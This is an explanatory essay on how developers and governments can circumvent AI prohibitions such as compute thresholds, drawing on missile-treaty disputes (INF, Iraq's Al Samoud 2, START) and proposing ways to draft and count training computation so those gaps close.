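# How AI prohibitions are circumvented, and how to draft and enforce them against it

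## How a prohibition can be obeyed and defeated

An AI prohibition is a law or treaty provision that forbids people to build, sell or use certain AI systems, or to do so beyond a stated limit. As with rules on tax, weapons and trade, people subject to it can sometimes follow its wording and still do what its drafters meant to prevent. A company might train a model just below a size limit, split one large job into two smaller ones, or move the work to a country where the rule does not apply.

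This is usually called circumvention, and drafters have good reason to expect it. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Hernandez (2025) predicts that AI companies' lawyers would identify the grey areas in any ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and advise on ways around it.

### Five terms

Suppose a council bars lorries with loads over 10 tonnes from an old bridge. A driver who crosses with 12 tonnes commits a **breach**, even if nobody sees. A haulier who splits the 12 tonnes between two lorries and sends them over nose to tail commits no breach, but the bridge carries the same load. This is **circumvention**, which tax lawyers call avoidance. It works because the council left a **loophole** by limiting the load of each lorry without considering the total load on the bridge.

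Now suppose the council, at the bus company's request, wrote an **exclusion** that leaves buses out of the definition of "lorry". Fire engines do count as lorries, but a separate sentence, called an **exemption**, lets them cross at any weight.

A bus driver who crosses with a full bus does not circumvent the rule, because the council accepted that result. A haulier who buys a retired fire engine to carry gravel does, because the council exempted fire engines with emergencies in mind. A loophole and an exclusion are both gaps and can look identical on paper, so a reader often needs the history of the text to find out whether its drafters knew about the gap and agreed to it.

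### What AI rules regulate

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and only in small part from instructions that a programmer wrote. Developers find useful values for the weights through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. An AI system is a model together with the software through which people use it.

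Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would take about 320 years at its full rated speed to perform 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Ten thousand of them would take about twelve days.

After the first long training run, a developer can fine-tune the finished model, training it a little further to give it a skill or a manner. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Inference is the running of a finished model. It leaves the weights unchanged, but a developer can often get better answers from the same model by using more computation. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, for instance to write code for the next model, without selling or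 releasing it to anyone else.

A drafter has to decide which of these activities a rule covers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, to ban superintelligent AI, takes a broad approach. The definitions in *Article II* count any process that optimises a model's parameters as a training run, including fine-tuning. The draft leaves prompting out of the research methods it restricts. Prompting means giving instructions to a finished model, which does not change its parameters.

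### The parts of a prohibition

A drafter can take a prohibition apart into an actor, an act, an object, a threshold, a purpose, a place and its exceptions. Not every prohibition has all seven. The following invented treaty clause does, and it is deliberately weak:

> No Party shall permit on its territory (a) the training of an AI model with more than 10^25 operations without a licence, or (b) the deployment of an AI system to design its successor without human approval. This Treaty does not apply to national defence.

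| Part | Words in the sample clause | A way around them |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "No Party shall permit" | A company works from a state that never joined. A government trains the model itself and argues that it "permits" nothing. |
| Act | "training"; "deployment" | A developer uses the system only internally and calls this research rather than deployment. |
| Object | "an AI model"; "its successor" | A developer trains several smaller models that work together. A system designs a model with another name, in another product line. |
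| Threshold | "more than 10^25 operations" | A developer stops just short, or splits the training into two runs and counts each alone. |
| Purpose | "to design its successor" | A developer deploys the system "to assist engineers", and it does most of the design work. |
| Place | "on its territory" | A developer rents computers abroad and directs the training from home. |
| Exceptions | "without a licence"; "without human approval"; "national defence" | A government licenses every applicant. An employee approves a thousand design changes with one click. A defence ministry commissions the model. |

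A strict judge would reject some of these moves, but the clause gives the judge little guidance because it doesn't define "operations", "deployment" or "approval" and sets no criteria for granting a licence. The clause's last sentence creates the largest loophole, because it exempts anything a government describes as defence from the whole treaty, not just from one of the two bans.

A requirement for "human approval" is weaker than it looks. In December 2025, 76 experts met behind closed doors in London to discuss which AI risks no one should be allowed to take. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary by The Future Society, the non-profit that convened them, reports a concern raised there that governments and leading AI companies would probably cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight is enough. Participants also observed that AI systems already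 help to train and improve other AI systems. If so, whether a system "designs its successor" is a matter of degree, and a developer can always claim that its own work falls just short of that.

The clause has three more weaknesses, all of them omissions. It does not state the treaty's purpose, so nobody can judge whether conduct defeats that purpose. It names no one to interpret the text, so each party will interpret it for itself. It provides no way to change the figure of 10^25 when training methods improve.

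### Bans, triggers and proposals

Few of the AI rules now in force ban anything outright. The clearest bans are in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ninth, which covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026. None of the nine depends on how much computation a developer used.

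The newest ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not building it. Hernandez likewise points out that Article 5 in general still allows a company to develop a prohibited system internally.

Developers take on duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting when they train a model with more than 10^25 operations under EU law, or more than 10^26 under California law. Both laws still allow the training, so a developer that stays below the threshold avoids only those duties. The sample clause prohibits training above the European threshold, which gives developers much more reason to stay under it.

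International bans on the most advanced AI are still proposals. The best known is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations now support it, including 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize.

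The campaign endorses no particular red line, but one of its examples would prohibit developing or deploying systems capable of significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. This is close to part (b) of the sample clause but harder to get around. It covers development as well as deployment, and it depends on what the system can do, so a developer could not avoid it by describing the system's task differently.

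With less than a month left, governments have not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states for a framework to manage AI risks within a year, though such a framework need not contain any prohibition (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

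The MIRI-linked draft treaty goes much further than the red lines call. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and any post-training run, such as fine-tuning, above 10^23. They would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to a new international agency before starting them, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The agency's council could authorise, by a two-thirds vote, larger runs for purposes such as medical technology. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

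### Precise rules and broad standards

A prohibition can be a precise rule, such as "no more than 10^25 operations", or a broad standard, such as "no dangerously capable models". The drafter of a rule decides in advance exactly what is forbidden, so anyone with the right records can check compliance. A standard leaves that decision to whoever applies it. Developers can plan around a rule because they know its exact limit. Planning around a standard is riskier, but honest developers cannot be sure they comply with it, and two governments applying it in good faith can disagree.

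Hernandez argues that prohibitions should be precise. Some proposals define the forbidden AI by its outcome, as any AI that could lead to human extinction, and Hernandez contends that such a rule cannot operate until it is too late. Hernandez answers the objection that courts handle vague terms every day by arguing that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive a wrong ruling on such an AI. The paper suggests banning measurable precursors instead, such as the ability to replicate without human help, much as nuclear agreements use fixed quantities like 8 kg of plutonium.

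Some of Hernandez's own evidence suggests that precise rules can be gamed too. Hernandez notes that multinational companies avoid perhaps 80% of what a tax law was meant to achieve while obeying its letter, by working right up to a legal line. Hernandez also expects companies to game limits on compute, which are about as precise as AI rules get. A precise limit helps only if what it measures stays closely tied to the danger. The London participants doubted that compute will, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it.

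Standards can be made more precise, up to a point. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends defining what conduct is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Its example of a hard case is a ban on "power-seeking" by AI systems, which it tentatively redefines as any action that substantially increases the system's capability to achieve goals in future. This definition is easier to test, but it might also cover an AI assistant that rents a larger server at its user's request. The article treats self-replication as an easier case, because copying involves identifiable actions.

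In practice drafters mix the two. The EU's new ban on sexual images is an example, and Jarovsky (2026) reproduces its wording in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider falls under the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose. If that were the only test, a company could avoid the ban by selling the same software as a photo editor. So the legislators added an alternative test, which covers a system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not built in "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Relabelling the software no longer helps, but lawyers will now argue about which safeguards are adequate.

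The legislators also specified that editing a picture does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the sexual activity shown. The law firm Cuatrecasas observes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the final text describes the triggering circumstances in more detail than either the Council or the Parliament had proposed.

The MIRI-linked draft combines a standard with numerical limits in another way. Its standard defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. The draft also includes a presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to prove that a limit was exceeded.

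### Staying under a limit

That presumption does not apply to a developer who stays below the limits, and a presumption that did would be hard to justify, because a limit exists so that people will stay below it. If licences are required from 10^25 operations, a developer who plans a run of 9 × 10^24 has, on the face of it, complied. The developer may also have reasons unrelated to the law. Smaller models are cheaper to train and run, and better methods may let a developer match last year's abilities with half the computation.

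Closeness to the limit is also weak evidence. A run at 99% of the limit looks more suspicious than one at 30%, but a company that wanted the largest run the law allows would also stop at 99%. Evidence of the company's reasons is stronger. An investigator might find that a plan for one large run became two runs the week after the government announced the rule, or that the company took on extra costs that make sense only as a way to get under the limit.

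The draft treaty's monitoring rules cover any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and parties may not break up a cluster "to evade this requirement". A laboratory with 20 H100s would be left with 14, below the threshold, whether it sold six to an unrelated buyer because it was short of money or moved six to a sister company across town. To tell whether it evaded the rule, an inspector has to find out who controls the other six.

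## Measuring range and counting weapons in missile treaties

An inspector can count a laboratory's chips by looking at them, but a missile's range is harder to establish because it changes with the weight of the warhead, the amount of fuel and the path the missile flies. Two governments can agree to ban missiles with a range over 500 km and still disagree about whether a particular missile is banned. Negotiators try to prevent such disputes with a counting rule, an agreed method for assigning a number to an item.

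### Two ways to measure range

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, nuclear or conventional, and never to have such missiles again. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

The treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) defines range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc. Its range was "the maximum range to which it has been tested", unless the treaty already listed the type. A cruise missile flies on wings with its engine running. Its range was the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel, whether or not it had ever flown that far.

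There is a practical case for measuring the range of ballistic and cruise missiles differently. Each side could track the other's ballistic missile tests, and a country is unlikely to rely on a ballistic missile that it has never flown to full range. A cruise missile flies low, can circle, and can take off with a half-empty tank, so the length of a test flight is poor evidence of how far it can fly.

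The negotiators also counted weapons by type. If one missile was of intermediate range, all missiles of that type counted as intermediate-range, and if a launcher had launched a banned missile, all launchers of its type were banned. This prevented either side from keeping a hundred identical missiles and claiming that only ten were the long-range version. Taking a missile apart did not avoid the ban, because the longest stage of a banned ballistic missile counted as a complete missile. Certain launch canisters also counted as missiles unless the owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that they were empty of missiles.

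### The RS-26

In 2012 Russia flew a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 km, just beyond the INF Treaty's upper limit. In later tests it flew the missile only about 2,000 km. Under the INF rule, a missile's longest test determined its range, so the RS-26 counted as an intercontinental missile and the ban did not apply. It fell instead under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons but did not ban them.

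American critics saw this as circumvention, arguing that Russia was building a weapon for targets in Europe and had used one long flight to exempt it from the ban. The counterargument is that every intercontinental missile can also hit nearer targets. Both parties knew this in 1987, and a rule based on a missile's shortest or usual flight would have banned weapons that both meant to keep. The United States never formally charged Russia with a breach over the RS-26.

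The critics would have had a stronger case with evidence that the missile could fly more than 5,500 km only with a lighter payload than it would carry in service. The counting rule did not require a test with a standard payload, and a drafter could have added that requirement in a few words. In November 2024, five years after the treaty ended, Russia fired an intermediate-range missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said its design was based on the RS-26.

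### The 9M729 and Russia's counter-charges

The United States accused Russia of an outright treaty breach over a cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) quotes the US finding that Russia had violated its duty not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. In 2016 the US government added that the ban therefore covered all missiles of that type and all launchers of the type used to launch or test it.

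Russia allegedly exploited an exception that let a party test a ship- or air-launched cruise missile from the ground if it used a fixed launcher that served only for tests. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and had then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test would look lawful on its own. But the exception applied only to missiles not meant for ground-based use, so if Coats's account is right, Russia broke the treaty and used the exception to hide it.

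Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied its alleged range, and in January 2019 Russian officers displayed its launch container and said it could fly at most 480 km. Under the treaty, compliance depended on how far the missile could fly on a full load of fuel, which nobody could determine from the outside of a container. The treaty also gave no neutral body the power to settle the dispute. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 edition of the same report.

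Russia had charges of its own, and each turned on a definition:

- **Launchers.** The United States installed Mk 41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania. On warships the same family of launchers fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, so Russia called the site a banned launcher. The American answer was that the Romanian launchers lacked the necessary equipment and software, and that nobody had launched a cruise missile from one on land. The text favoured the United States, because it classed launchers by what they had contained, launched or tested and not by what they might launch. But on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty lapsed, the US military fired a cruise missile more than 500 km from a Mk 41 on land. Officials said that the Romanian launchers had a different configuration.
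- **Target missiles.** To practise missile defence, the United States fired targets that flew much like banned missiles. It relied on an exception for research boosters, which the negotiators had hedged with checkable conditions. Each party could have at most 35 launchers for them, fixed above ground at listed sites, and had to give ten days' notice of a launch.
- **Drones.** The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. An armed drone fits those words. The United States replied that a drone comes home and lands, while a missile does not. That is a sensible distinction, but the negotiators had not written it down. The words "one-way" would have done it.

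### Iraq's Al Samoud 2

The dispute over Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile ended in a ruling because the UN Security Council had imposed the range limit and sent inspectors to apply it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. A monitoring plan extended the ban to any delivery system capable of exceeding 150 km "regardless of payload", as UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) recounts. UNMOVIC became the inspection body in 1999, after its predecessor, UNSCOM, left Iraq in December 1998.

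Iraq could lawfully build shorter-range missiles, and it kept doing so. It developed the Al Samoud 2 while no inspectors were in the country, using engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. It declared the missile and its test results to the UN in December 2002. The missile had flown more than 150 km in 13 of 40 tests, according to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, a US government news report. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, gave the longest flight as 183 km (Blix 2003, *An Update on Inspection*).

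An excess of 33 km gives the missile 22% more range, so its crew can hit the same target from anywhere in a circle with almost 50% more area (1.22² is about 1.49) and has many more places to hide.

Green Left's *Blix disappoints Washington warmongers* reported that Iraqi officials told Blix the final version of the missile would stay below 150 km because guidance systems and other equipment still to be fitted would reduce its range. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, called the missile "practically within the range we are allowed to have", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Big test for pride of Iraqi arsenal* (2003).

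The point about equipment had some technical merit, since extra weight shortens a missile's flight. But Iraq could have removed the weight later, and the plan's wording covered what a missile was capable of. Blix called the test results significant but did not treat them as conclusive. He asked Iraq to stop flight tests and convened missile experts from seven countries, including Russia and China. They concluded unanimously, from Iraq's own data, that both versions of the missile could exceed 150 km. The missile was therefore prohibited, as Blix (2003) told the Council in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*.

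The same experts declined to condemn a second missile, the Al Fatah, without better data, although Iraq had flown it 161 km. Under the INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles, that flight would have set the missile's range at 161 km, and no further data would have been needed.

Iraq accepted the ruling and began destroying the missiles on 1 March 2003. The IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear agency, reported that Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads under supervision by 17 March. Iraqi officials put total production at about 100, according to Dawn's *Six more missiles destroyed*. The inspectors then left before the work was finished because an American-led invasion was coming. The ruling settled whether the missile was lawful, but the larger dispute about Iraq's weapons continued.

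The inspectors concluded from the episode that a range limit alone is not enough for a missile still in development, because its makers can later change the payload, the fuel load or the moment at which the engine cuts out. UNSCOM had therefore added limits that an inspector could check with little ambiguity. Iraq was to keep liquid-fuelled missiles under 600 mm in diameter and not convert SA-2 missiles or their parts for use against ground targets. Iraq never formally accepted these limits, but UNMOVIC found that it kept to them while inspectors were present. After the inspectors left, Iraq widened the Al Samoud to 760 mm.

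A diameter limit is a proxy for range, so it also forbids a wide missile that would fly only 100 km and doesn't restrict a slim one with a better engine. But an inspector can apply it with a tape measure before the first flight. Proxies can also slow a builder without stopping the work. Inspectors limited Iraq's mixers for solid propellant to 210 litres, so Iraq made each Al Fatah motor from five separate batches. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) notes that Iraq was still having trouble producing good motors this way.

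### Trading payload for range

Iraq had already shown how much range a missile can gain by giving up payload. In the 1980s its engineers turned the Soviet Scud-B into the Al Hussein missile. They cut the explosive from 800 to 190 kg and added 1,040 kg of propellant, which raised the range from 280 to 600 km, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*.

Trading payload for range matters most when a limit combines the two. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among 35 countries that restrict their exports of missiles and drones. Its strictest category covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports.

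A hypothetical missile weighs 1,200 kg empty and holds 2,100 kg of fuel. Its exhaust leaves the engine at u = 2,200 metres per second. If we ignore air resistance, gravity during the burn and the curve of the Earth, its speed when the fuel runs out is v = u × ln(m₀/m₁), where m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ the mass after the burn. Its maximum range is v²/g, with g = 9.81 metres per second squared.

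| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass after the burn | Speed after the burn | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 kg | 4,000 kg | 1,900 kg | 1,638 m/s | 273 km |
| 500 kg | 3,800 kg | 1,700 kg | 1,770 m/s | 319 km |
| 400 kg | 3,700 kg | 1,600 kg | 1,844 m/s | 347 km |

An exporter could advertise this missile as carrying 700 kg for 273 km, which is below the range threshold, or 400 kg for 347 km, which is below the payload threshold. But it can also carry 500 kg for 319 km, which meets both thresholds. MTCR members therefore agreed to consider the trade-off between range and payload when they classify a system. They also define range as the farthest a system is designed to fly with full tanks on the most favourable flight path, regardless of operating restrictions such as the reach of a radio link.

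A government can also exploit the trade-off between payload and range under a limit it sets for itself. Iran announced a range limit of 2,000 km in 2015, but according to Iran Watch, its Khorramshahr missile could almost certainly fly further with a lighter warhead. Other governments can learn little from a range figure unless the payload is also stated.

Large drones caused the MTCR a different problem. Many can carry 500 kg for 300 km, so the members' rules put them in the same category as large missiles, and the United States was refusing to sell them to allies who could buy fighter jets. It could not persuade the other members to amend the list, so it changed its own policy instead. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as belonging to the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of advanced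 drones as it reviews crewed aircraft, not as missiles. The speed test separates slow surveillance drones from most cruise missiles, but it does not measure how much a drone can carry or how far.

### Warheads counted by agreement

Range rules are based on measurements, even if poor ones. For warheads, the two nuclear superpowers sometimes agreed to use counts they knew were wrong.

START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers. The parties attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile rather than looking inside every one. Under the treaty text hosted by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation, the number for an existing type came from an agreed list, and the number for a new type was the most warheads with which its owner had flight-tested it. A missile of a type listed at ten warheads counted as ten even if its owner had loaded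 only six.

The rules for bombers, by contrast, undercounted warheads. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight, though it could carry up to 16. These lower counts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind. Other heavy bombers counted as one warhead each, however many bombs they could hold.

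New START, which applied from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of attributing a number to it. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host country opened the missile's nose and let them count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. But the treaty now counted every nuclear bomber as a single warhead. Sixty bombers with room for 20 cruise missiles each, or 1,200 in total, would have used only 60 of the 1,550 warheads each side was allowed.

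The parties had reasons to accept this. Their bombers were not normally loaded with nuclear weapons, so a count of the weapons on board would have come to zero, which would have been no more informative. To count the weapons available for loading, inspectors would have had to enter storage bunkers, and neither military wanted that. Bombers are also slow and poorly suited to a surprise attack, so both sides were content to treat them leniently. Each side could also count the other's bombers by satellite.

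The number of warheads a treaty assigns to a weapon affects what governments build, even when that number is false. If a bomber carrying 20 weapons counts as one warhead and a missile carrying three counts as three, a government with little room under its warhead limit has a reason to keep its bombers and cut its missiles. START I's negotiators partly wanted that result. A drafter who assigns numbers this way should work out which choices they encourage and decide whether that is acceptable.

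### Choices for a drafter

Tested performance is a good measure when the other parties can observe every test and nobody would trust an untested weapon. Under START I, a government could keep a new missile's count low by testing it with three warheads when it had room for ten, but if it loaded all ten in a war, it would be relying on a load it had never flown. Potential performance is the safer measure where tests are easy to hide or hold back, but someone has to calculate it. That went comparatively smoothly in the Iraqi case because the inspectors had the maker's data and the authority to convene a panel. The INF parties had no equivalent for the 9M729.

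Counting by type means inspectors don't have to examine each item, but it also catches some harmless ones. It also shifts disputes to what counts as a type. An owner who can't deny that a missile is banned may claim that a slightly altered version is a new missile, so the drafter needs to specify measurable differences, such as length or the number of stages, that a new type must show.

Actual warhead counts are fairer than attributed ones, but they depend on continued access. New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so neither side could open the other's missiles to check. Attributed counts remain much more usable without inspectors, as long as satellites can still count the items they are assigned to.

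The sample clause needs at least a reference to an agreed method of counting its operations:

> (a) the training of an AI model with more than 10^25 operations, **counted by the method in Annex A**, without a licence

Training compute is itself a proxy, and a developer can spread one run across several firms or countries, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a problem of accounting and attribution. Annex A will have to deal with both issues.

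## Deciding which computation counts toward a training limit

Annex A has to settle which operations count toward the total, and that can decide whether a developer needs a licence. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations to pretrain a model, which is the first long stage of training, on a huge collection of text and other data. An older model used another 3 × 10^24 operations to write part of that collection, and such machine-written material is called synthetic data. The developer then uses 2 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers.

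| What counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and synthetic data | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| All three | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The developer did the same work in every row. Writing synthetic data and doing reinforcement learning both improve the finished model, but the developer's lawyers could argue that writing synthetic data isn't training, because it changes no weights. They could say much the same about reinforcement learning, where a lot of the computation goes into producing attempts rather than adjusting the model. A developer can move work from one activity to another, so if only pretraining counts, it will do less pretraining and more of everything else.

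### The European and Californian wording

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) stress the word "cumulative" in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, because it implies that computation from several stages is added together. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of these stages. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also count computation used to generate synthetic data. The developer in the example would therefore exceed the European threshold.

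The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The text mentions neither synthetic data nor failed runs. If the sample clause borrowed this wording, 8 × 10^24 of the developer's operations would certainly count, but the developer could dispute the other 3 × 10^24. A regulator would say that a model is "trained using" the computation that produced its training data. The developer would reply that the legislators listed what they wanted to include and did not list that computation.

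California counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the European article mentions only floating-point ones. Integer and floating-point are two ways for a computer to handle numbers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) notes that developers can do part of a training run in integers with little loss of accuracy. On a literal reading, those integer operations don't count toward the European total. The sample clause says only "operations", which covers both kinds, but Annex A should say that it does.

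California's text is also better on timing. It applies to anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross its threshold. In the example, the total reaches 10^25 halfway through reinforcement learning. If the duty to hold a licence began only then, the developer would have to stop mid-run or break the law while its application was pending. The law should require the developer to hold a licence before starting any stage in which it expects to cross the limit.

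### Failed runs and the seven principles

Developers throw away much of what they train. They may build several versions of a model and keep the best, or abandon a run that goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommended in 2024 that developers leave discarded branches out of the count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this would let developers hide substantial parts of a project. They propose seven principles instead:

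1. Count all the computation and technical costs that go into developing a model, including synthetic data, discarded versions and any model trained to teach the final one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure left out the model whose outputs helped to train it.
2. Leave out free, openly available models and data that the developer got from others. Their history is often impossible to trace, and everyone else can use them too.
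3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rule doesn't punish a developer for safety testing.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for instance when a developer buys answers from another company's model.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for computation and cost, either of which triggers the rule. Machine-written data takes a lot of computation but little money, and human-written data the reverse.
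7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

Counting failed runs is the most debatable of these choices. A run that crashed and left nothing behind does not make the final model more dangerous, and if failed runs counted, a developer with unreliable machines would reach the limit sooner than a competitor with good ones. But failed runs teach developers which settings work, and a developer that could exclude them would have a reason to call many runs failures.

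The practical argument for counting all computation is that an inspector can check the total. Ten thousand H100 chips can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If a developer running that many chips for 30 days says its model took 6 × 10^24, it has to account for the rest of the machine time. The developer also has to prove each deduction, whereas a limit that counted only "training" would require the inspector to prove what each job was for, even though the developer holds most of the evidence.

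California law also largely supports counting every operation. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the criteria for reviewing SB 53's definitions: people should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Counting every operation does well on simplicity and verification but less well on early notice, because nobody knows in advance how many runs will fail. That matters less under limb (a), which requires a licence, than it would under an absolute ban, because a developer whose failed runs push it toward the limit can still apply for a licence.

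The deduction for safety work needs narrow wording. The computation used to train a model to refuse criminal requests could reasonably be deducted, but the same training run often makes the model better at following instructions in general. Casper and colleagues would allow the deduction only if the work has no side effect on the model's abilities, and they would require a justification that an auditor can examine. If that is too hard to enforce, a drafter could drop the deduction and set the limit slightly higher.

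A separate cost threshold suits a domestic law better than a treaty. When a company buys computing from an unrelated supplier, its invoices are easier to audit than the number of operations it ran. But a state laboratory can buy electricity, chips and labour from other state bodies at whatever price the government chooses, so foreign inspectors could learn little from its costs.

### Growing a model, and computation at the time of use

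In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds weights to it and continues training. Annex A should at least add the computation used to train the small model to the computation used after the expansion. Otherwise the developer could reset the count to zero each time it enlarged the model.

Pistillo and Villalobos go further and recommend that regulators take into account the computation that expansion saves, which they estimate at 20 to 76%. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 operations training a model with expansion. The result would match a model trained from scratch with 7.5 × 10^24 operations if the saving is 20% (6 ÷ 0.8), or with 2.5 × 10^25 if it is 76% (6 ÷ 0.24). The limit of 10^25 lies between these totals, so two honest inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments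 that were not designed to measure such savings. A prohibition should therefore count the operations actually performed. If expansion becomes common, lowering the limit is simpler than adjusting each model's total by a disputed percentage.

Computation at the time of use can also improve a model's answers, but it is harder to fit into a training limit. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computation per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training. For maths and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform about as well as one trained with 10^26, though only within certain limits.

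They recommend that regulators consider this computation when they calculate thresholds. But it happens after training, the user decides how much to use, and the amount can vary by question. A sum over all users would measure a model's popularity more than its ability. The developer also pays for training once, while a user pays for longer thinking with every answer, so a small model that thinks longer is an expensive substitute for a large one in everyday use. It is a more realistic substitute for a few very valuable tasks, such as designing a better AI system. Limb (b) of the sample clause is the better place to deal with that, since it concerns what a system does.

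Annex A can count only the operations performed during development. These include running a model to write synthetic data or to produce attempts for reinforcement learning, but not running the finished model to answer a customer's question. A government worried about computation used to run finished models can require testers to give a model plenty of computation before anyone decides how capable it is.

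### Splitting a run

Even a complete list of activities fails if a developer can split the work and count each part separately. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring. A developer might pass partly trained weights from one cloud account to the next, keeping each account's share below the limit. It might train copies of a model on several accounts or sites at the same time and combine the results at intervals. It might also disguise the training as another job, such as a weather simulation.

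The name comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. An aggregation rule requires banks to add up the cash a customer deposits in a single day. A separate criminal law prohibits splitting deposits to avoid the report, even if the money was earned legally. The aggregation rule requires no proof of motive, but it doesn't cover deposits made on different days. The criminal law does, but a prosecutor has to prove that the customer meant to avoid the report.

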